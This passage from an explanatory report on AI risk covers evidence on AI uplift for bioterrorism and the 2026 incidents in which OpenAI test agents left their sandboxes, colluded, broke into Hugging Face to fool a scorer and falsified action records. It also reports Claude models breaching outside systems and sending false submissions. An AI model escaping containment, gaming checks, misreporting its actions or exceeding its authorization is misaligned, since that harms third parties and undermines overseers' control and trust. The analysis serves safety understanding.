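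Some biologists think people already rely too much on the skill barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so security shouldn't depend on attackers lacking experience. Their employer, SecureBio, works on preventing such misuse.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known group to try biological attacks and fail was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with about 10,000 members in Japan and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It had trained scientists and its own laboratories. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, but these attempts are not known to have killed anyone. In 1993 members sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building, and neighbours complained about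 the smell. The strain was a practically harmless one used in animal vaccines.

The group had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

Aum's failure suggests that money, scientists and several years of effort are not enough. A good adviser might have corrected some of its mistakes, and a modern AI model might fill that role. But the group was also secretive and hasty, and people were afraid to give its leader bad news. A model would not have solved those problems. Aum is also only one case, from a time when much of biology was slower and more expensive. Neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin normally spreads from person to person, so Aum's experience is a poor guide to a group trying to start a pandemic.

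### A trial in a real laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial of uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the web and watch videos. One group could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that screen for dangerous requests switched off.

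Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone on tasks that represented stages of making a virus, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Staff gave them safety training, a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

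So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

There were some signs that AI helped. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without, though this difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far. After the trial, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

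The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into a single project. But it was harder in that they couldn't work together, study at home or continue after eight weeks, as a determined group could.

### Tests on paper

Written tests give a very different impression. The Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge of how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. According to a METR (2026) post by a member of the Active Site trial's team, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities in early 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, cautions that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Of the test's 279 questions,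 172 require the reader to interpret an image, so developers who report results for only the text questions cover well under half of the test.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio tested whether beginners could use this knowledge. Ten participants had no scientific background and answered written questions both with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and most of them did a single longer task, either with or without AI. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

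Beginners with AI scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for beginners with only the internet and 22.2% for experts without AI. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, the three groups scored 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%. In molecular biology, however, the experts outscored the beginners with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, and most answers were still wrong. The study describes beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one long virology task, beginners with AI did slightly worse than those without. The participants had been given the key scientific paper, so AI could not help by finding it.

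The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar uplift in planning. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without expertise who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet.

### Why the results disagree

The laboratory trial and Zhang's study used mostly the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the disagreement must come mainly from the tasks and the people. Experts write the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, using the right terms and including the relevant details. A beginner at a laboratory bench may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills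 are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

People also didn't use the models as well as they could have. In Zhang's study, models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Still, it isn't clear that using AI more would have helped. Hong and colleagues found no link between how heavily people used AI and whether they succeeded at the cell task, but AISI reports that novices who interacted more with the model in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed. AISI has not published figures for those studies, so it's hard to know how much weight to give this finding.

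Another explanation is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on a planning step that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got this step right, but only 12 of them went on to complete the task, which suggested that most people failed because they lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed, however, that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

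The people who planned correctly may also have been better at practical work, in which case fixing everybody's plan would not have raised the success rate to 41%. But the finding weakens the claim that AI failed mainly because it couldn't teach manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. Most forecasters expected only a little more, and their median forecast for an AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but they made these forecasts before the new analysis came out.

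### How far behind are open models?

The models in these studies belonged to companies that could restrict them. The pathogen scenario needs an open-weight model, and those have generally been less capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated a gap of about three months.

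Other measurements give longer gaps. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, so the private figures may be closer to the truth.

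None of these estimates is specifically about biology. An open model could match a closed one at programming and still know less virology, particularly if its developer left dangerous material out of the training data. Even so, the gap between open and closed models is short compared with the time since the trials. The o3 model, which outscored most virologists, gets about 147 on Epoch's general index, and an open model released in January 2026 gets about 148. So anyone can probably download a model roughly as capable overall as those in the 2025 laboratory trial. The trial is more informative about today's open models than about today's best closed ones.

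### The yearly risk

Forecasters have tried to turn this evidence into probabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its estimate on a simple model that combines historical cases with expert judgement. The table compares both with the survey by Parry and colleagues.

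| Basis | Event | Yearly risk | Assumed change | Yearly risk after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people | 0.3% | AI gains several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| Median of the laboratory trial's forecasters | Human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage | 0.3% | A repeat of the trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
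| GovAI's model | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps to plan an attack | 1.0% |

These small annual risks add up over time. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3%, and at 1.5% a year it is about 14%. The rise in annual risk that GovAI gives, from 0.15% to 1.0%, would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

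The estimates are rough. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The first two rows of the table also include accidents, such as a leak from a legitimate laboratory, so only part of the risk comes from terrorists. GovAI's figure depends on an assumption that the laboratory trial neither confirmed nor ruled out. The trial, which used tasks easier than making influenza, found no increase in success with AI, but its confidence interval extended to an increase of almost 11 percentage points.

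Of the 65 people who answered the survey again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median forecast fell by about a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%. The result seemed reassuring and surprised most of these respondents, but a modest change was sensible because the trial was small and the models it tested would soon be out of date.

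### The dispute over open weights

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude model for worrying biological research, and said it had blocked them (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). If the scientists had run an open model on their own computers, its developer could not have noticed, and the only records would have been those they chose to keep.

As AISI points out, the developer of an open model also can't repair a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, with developers tightening their safeguards if a trial finds that a released model is more dangerous than they thought. This works only if a release can be reversed. If a trial found large uplift from an open model six months after its release, it would be too late to protect anyone from that model.

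Supporters of open models can argue that publishing a model's weights adds little risk if a terrorist can get the same answers from a similar closed model. Closed models haven't been very secure. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, and in Zhang's study, about 90% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. But the best closed models are becoming harder to misuse. AISI's experts took ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. As closed models become more secure, an equally capable open model adds more risk.

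Openness also has benefits for defence. A public health laboratory can run an open model on confidential patient data without sending it to a company, adapt the model to a local disease, and keep using it if a supplier goes bankrupt or changes its terms. Vaccine researchers need to ask about dangerous viruses, and the filters on closed models sometimes block legitimate questions. Safety researchers can test new protections on an open model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions easier collaboration as another advantage. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but that developers should test all powerful models, not just open ones.

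Filtering the training data may be a compromise. AISI reports early evidence that a developer can remove certain harmful material without making the model much worse at other things. Most users of an open model would lose nothing, since a teacher or a programmer has no use for detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Filtering would mainly affect people working on vaccines and treatments, and companies could give them supervised access to a closed model instead. It is unclear how well filtering works, or whether a user could put the knowledge back.

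A ban on open models in one country would not remove the ones people already have, and developers elsewhere might continue to release them. But delay can still be valuable. If dangerous abilities appear first in well-protected closed models, governments have some months to prepare before open models catch up. The current gap is long enough to issue a warning or tighten the screening of DNA orders, but not to rebuild a country's public health system.

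### Tracing an outbreak

Suppose an outbreak happens and somebody suspects a group with an open model. To use the outbreak as evidence about AI, investigators would have to establish that people caused it, then find out who, and then work out whether AI made a difference. If they had a 70% chance of success at the first step, 50% at the second and 40% at the third, they would reach a full answer only 14% of the time. These percentages are invented, but past cases suggest they aren't too pessimistic.

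The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed almost seven years after the first known cases, even though scientists published the virus's genome within weeks. Many virologists think it passed naturally from animals to people. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. A World Health Organization advisory group concluded that year that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but the group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it needed.

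A government can also hide the truth. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Some Western scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official story plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team that interviewed the victims' families and worked out where each victim had been. In 1994 the team reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory on the same day. Good public evidence had taken 15 years to obtain, even though the outbreak was in one city and there was an obvious suspect.

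In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. This was clearly an attack, and investigators had the envelopes, the handwriting and the bacteria. Even so, the FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who turned out to be innocent and received a $5.8 million settlement. In 2008 it concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist, was responsible. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a panel of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

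Sometimes nobody notices an attack. Aum sprayed a substance over Tokyo in 1993, and scientists confirmed what it was only years later, by examining a sample that local officials had kept.

None of these investigations involved AI. Investigators probably couldn't tell from a pathogen's genome whether its makers had asked a chatbot for help. The company running a closed model might have records, but it might have deleted them or be reluctant to hand them over. If the group used an open model, the evidence would be on its own computers, and the police would have to find them before someone destroyed them.

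The group's use of AI would be almost no evidence that it needed AI. If most science students use a chatbot for their coursework, most would-be terrorists with a scientific education will probably use one too, whether or not it helps them much. Investigators would learn more from the group's history. If its members had failed repeatedly for two years, then started using a model that identified their mistakes, and then succeeded within a month, investigators could reasonably conclude that the model had helped.

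### If the case were proved

The culprits' skills would be more informative about how much AI had helped than the death toll, which would depend mainly on the pathogen and on how well health services responded. Suppose a group without any training has a 5% chance of success if AI provides large uplift and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. If such a group succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 10, and someone who had put the chance of large uplift at 20% should raise it to about 71%. If an experienced virologist leads the group, the chances of success might be 30% with large uplift and 20% without it. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the same person should go from 20% to about 27%.

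A proven case with an untrained group would show that beginners can succeed in the laboratory. It would also strengthen the case against releasing similar models openly, but only if a closed model would have refused to help. Investigators could check this under secure conditions by putting the group's questions to the closed models available at the time. If those models also answered, the problem would be with safeguards in general, and a law that covered only open models would leave much of it unsolved.

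The case would show that people can misuse AI, but it would be little evidence about loss of control. The model would have done what its users asked, which has little bearing on whether future AI systems will resist their operators. A government that responded by restricting who could use powerful models might reduce the risk from terrorists without reducing the risk from an AI system that pursued goals of its own. Some measures against misuse can even make a model harder to control. Training a model to refuse its users makes it less obedient, which helps against a terrorist but is a problem if the model later refuses a legitimate order to shut down.

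An outbreak would also be a terrible way to learn any of this. Nobody can halt a contagious disease the way an exchange halts trading. The outbreak might already be a catastrophe by the time investigators knew it was man-made. A severe pandemic would also occupy the officials and scientists whose attention a warning is supposed to attract.

### A foiled plot

If the police stopped the group before it released anything, they could learn much of the same information without the deaths. They would have the suspects, the equipment, the computers and perhaps the full record of what the group had asked the model. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made ricin, a plant poison, and was planning an attack, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The police had his materials and purchase records, so they did not have to infer what he was doing from where victims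 fell ill.

It would be harder to establish whether the plot would have worked. If police had raided Aum in 1993, they would have found laboratories, scientists and anthrax, and newspapers would probably have reported that thousands had narrowly escaped death, although the strain was practically harmless. Experts would have to examine what the group had made and which steps remained. Police are also more likely to catch careless groups, so the plots they uncover may make terrorists look less competent than they are.

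A foiled plot might also persuade fewer people. Prosecutors and intelligence agencies may keep the most important details secret, partly to avoid helping the next group. As with other near misses, the public could easily conclude that the system worked. But a foiled plot would allow a test that few outbreaks would. Researchers could recruit volunteers with the suspects' level of training, give half of them the model the suspects used, and ask them all to attempt harmless versions of the same tasks. If the volunteers with the model did much better, governments would have a measurement of uplift based on a real case in which nobody died.

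## What did the real AI incidents of 2026 show, and how did governments respond?

The AI incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents sometimes break into other organisations' computers without being told to, and that the agents' developers may not notice for a week or longer. Governments responded with inquiries, statements and a voluntary agreement, but by early December these had not produced a new rule with stated penalties for AI companies.

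The best-documented incident happened in July, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to score well on a test, and nobody involved meant any harm, which makes this the closest real case to the hypothetical crash and power cut.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent has to break into a piece of software and prove it by producing a secret code called a flag. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many left their test environment and began to cooperate. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging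 Face's systems and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

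When OpenAI (2026) first admitted responsibility, it said the models had been looking for the test's answers. The outside researchers found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. The scorer OpenAI was using made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

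The flag was a proxy objective, meant to show that an agent could break into a particular program, but the agents pursued it by other means. Marklund and colleagues imagined a coding agent altering the simulator used to test its work, and these agents spent much of their effort on similar things.

Hard tasks seem to have caused most of the trouble. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some may have been impossible. OpenAI found that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and as they spent more effort on reasoning, some turned to riskier methods.

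### How long it took to notice

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents overload an internal service |
| 8 July | OpenAI restarts its security tests, and agents get back online |
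| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

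OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after some of its staff saw the first signs in May. The people who investigated in July did not know what those staff had noticed. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

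OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on this test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch something new.

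Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not who was running the agent. OpenAI had the agents' records, so it identified the culprit within a day once it knew where to look. If a criminal group had run the agents, investigators might still be looking for those records. Hugging Face's staff used open models to reconstruct the attack, which shows how such models can help defenders.

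The public misunderstood the agents' motive for five weeks, even though OpenAI had transcripts of their reasoning. Officials who responded in July or early August relied on a story about stolen answers. The error was probably harmless here, since the precautions would be similar for either motive, but few investigators of a future disaster will have evidence this good.

### What the incident showed

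The incident showed most clearly that AI agents can do harmful things that nobody ordered, even while recognising that those things are out of bounds. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered its goal. Another had decided against running code on Hugging Face's systems, but it took a different agent's message, the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, as permission and ran the code.

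Agents also influenced one another on a large scale. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from taking private data. The agents had different tasks and were supposed to work alone, yet most ended up doing the same thing, much like the trading agents in the hypothetical market crash.

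OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and it was one in the broad sense. Nobody died, and OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected. The incident looks like a deviation, the mildest of the three grades of loss of control that Stix and colleagues use.

The incident did not show that the agents had lasting hostile goals. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents considered tampering with the records of their actions, their stated reason was always to trick the automated scorer, never to deceive people. The attack on Hugging Face faded after many of the runs had ended and the agents had found little that would help them with the scorer. A model's written reasoning isn't a perfect guide to why it acts, but in this case it fit the agents' behaviour well.

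The incident also did not show that AI could cause a catastrophe. Getting into one technology company's servers is much less serious than disabling a country's power grid and keeping it disabled. *A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer column about how few people seemed ready to accept the incident's implications, noted that safety experts thought OpenAI's models had now reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. The experts were judging what the models might be able to do, and Hugging Face's losses were small by comparison.

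The evidence about loss of control is harder to weigh. People who worry about it have long predicted that a capable system will seek access and resources whatever its goal, because they are useful for almost anything. Some of OpenAI's agents did stop working on their own tasks and began to collect credentials and other things that might be useful to the group. About a fifth of the agents that the outside researchers studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. On the five-level scale used by researchers at IST, concealment is one sign that people are losing the ability to intervene.

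But the agents had not become hard to stop. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on the day of the alert, and neither its report nor the outside one describes agents resisting. This is only weakly reassuring, because for most of the attack nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop them. In early July, staff closed off some of the agents' routes without understanding what the agents were doing, and other agents found new routes within days.

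McCaslin and colleagues' forecasters had answered a question about how much a costly incident of AI deception should change estimates of the risk. If the July incident counts as one, their answers imply that a superforecaster who began at 0.25% should now put the risk at about 0.75%, and an expert who began at 17% should put it at about 19%. Some people would say it doesn't count, because the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program.

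Even people close to the work were surprised. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* says an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon seemed "spooked". On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Joseph Carlsmith's argument about quiet periods is one reason that could be true. The July agents wrote their plans in full on a message board that investigators could read afterwards, and a more capable system might not leave such a record.

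### Was it just a security lapse?

Many people saw the incident as an ordinary failure of computer security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, initially called it "a significant security incident" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). There are good reasons for this view. OpenAI had told the models to hack and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. It had left off the filters it uses in its products, and it was not running its best monitors. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

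On this reading, the incident shows much about how OpenAI ran its tests and very little about the AI systems the public uses. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, was also suspicious of the company's announcement, which he described to Straight Arrow, for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". An AI company can benefit from a story in which its product is frighteningly capable.

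The lapse in security gave the agents their opportunity, but it doesn't explain what they did with it, because a simple program such as a calculator would have stayed in the same test environment.

A hundredfold reduction may also be less comforting than it sounds. If OpenAI ran 30,000 agents and 2% of them would break into an outside system, the extra safeguards would cut the number of such agents from 600 to six. Six might still be enough, since one agent could share a discovery with hundreds of others. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

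I think both readings are right, but about different models. The incident is poor evidence about how released chatbots will behave, because they have much stronger safeguards, but it is better evidence about the most capable models, which developers have for months before anyone else can use them and often test with safeguards off.

Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions it gave the agents. If OpenAI told them to get the flag by any means, the attack would be less surprising than if it told them to stay within the test environment. The outside researchers who investigated the attack took no payment, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

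### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into three outside organisations' systems during security tests, which suggests that the cause was not one company's carelessness. Anthropic had found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models had internet access, according to SecurityWeek. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and a fourth case was found there in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January.

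So the attack on Hugging Face was only the first publicly known break-in of this kind. The January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, which is unsurprising given the number of transcripts. If each of the first three incidents took up one transcript, an employee who read 1,000 of the 141,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them.

These cases make it harder to blame OpenAI alone, but they are not fully independent evidence, because both companies ran similar tests on similarly trained models.

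On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reports that Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions on data that required payment or permission. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

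Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. One model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

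In some ways, the White House responded most strongly to these milder cases. Its AI task force announced the same day that reporting such incidents was "not optional". The break-ins at private companies had been better evidence of danger, but this time the models had misused the government's own systems. As with the Colonial Pipeline attack, officials seem to have reacted more to who was affected than to what the event showed.

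### The Binance theft

In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). A November report by Futurism on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

People disagree about whether AI made much difference. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance rather than to the attacker, and that the other steps needed no AI.

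To settle this, investigators would have to establish whether the hackers could have succeeded without the tool. If they could have got the same access with an employee's password, AI was incidental. If the tool had permissions that no single employee had, Binance's decision to use it may have made the theft possible. Either way, this was misuse, so it provides little evidence about loss of control.

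The dispute matters to anyone who judges warning shots by their damage. The theft cost more than the $1 billion that Rosenberg and colleagues had set for the first of two escalating warning shots. Whether it could qualify depends on how much AI was to blame, and reasonable people could disagree about that after reading the same investigation. The July incident cost far less but is much better evidence of how AI agents behave.

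### How governments responded

Governments and international bodies said a great deal between August and December, but most of it was not binding on AI companies.

| Response in 2026 | Date | Legal force by early December |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with AI companies | 29 September | Voluntary |
| White House demand that companies report incidents | 9 October | "Not optional", but with no stated penalty |
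| European Commission's requests for information | October | An inquiry under an existing law |
| UN Secretary-General's call for a global framework | 23 November | A statement |
| Deadlines for outside auditors and internal controls | 3 December | Part of the voluntary accord |

In early August the White House was already discussing confidential safety measures with AI companies. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented both as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

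On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, which sounded more like regulation. But Curi and colleagues point out that it did not explain how it would enforce this or what would happen to a company that stayed silent. A week later, the task force adopted its charter and started a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

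On 3 December the task force and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they also set January deadlines for control standards and reviews by their boards. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law, but it might lose the administration's goodwill and perhaps federal contracts.

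Auditors whom a company chooses and pays have a reason to go easy on it, so a government body that could check their work would help. The US has a centre in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI, but in November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about the centre's independence.

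The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that requires developers to reduce the risks from their models. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. Legislators had set that date long before the July incident, so the new powers were not a response to it.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of early December, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

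The AI Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models were in tests when they broke into other systems. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as an open question. If the exemption covers such tests, the law will have a serious gap, because developers test their most capable models before they sell them, often with fewer safeguards.

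On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He can't require any country to take part.

A company that repeated OpenAI's mistakes in December would face much the same legal rules as it had in July. The exceptions are the EU's new powers and a few state laws on reporting incidents, which legislators had mostly drafted beforehand. This doesn't mean governments ignored the warning, since five months is a short time to write a law, and an inquiry or a voluntary accord can lead to one.

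### What the companies changed

The companies' own changes were more concrete. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in many more of its tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and say so when a task seems impossible, which addresses the apparent cause of most of the trouble in July.

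In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had tightened those standards after the July incident, so the incident may well have contributed to the decision. Delaying a release costs a company money, so it is better evidence of a change in policy than a statement. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

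Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new program that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its standard test environment to reach outside systems. It did find that models had made use of mistakes in how staff set up some of the environments.

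These measures address the specific failures of 2026, and a government could hardly have introduced them so quickly. But the companies can also drop them quickly. OpenAI sets its own standards and decides whether a model meets them, and a competitor that skipped the same precautions could release its models sooner.

### Did the public change its mind?

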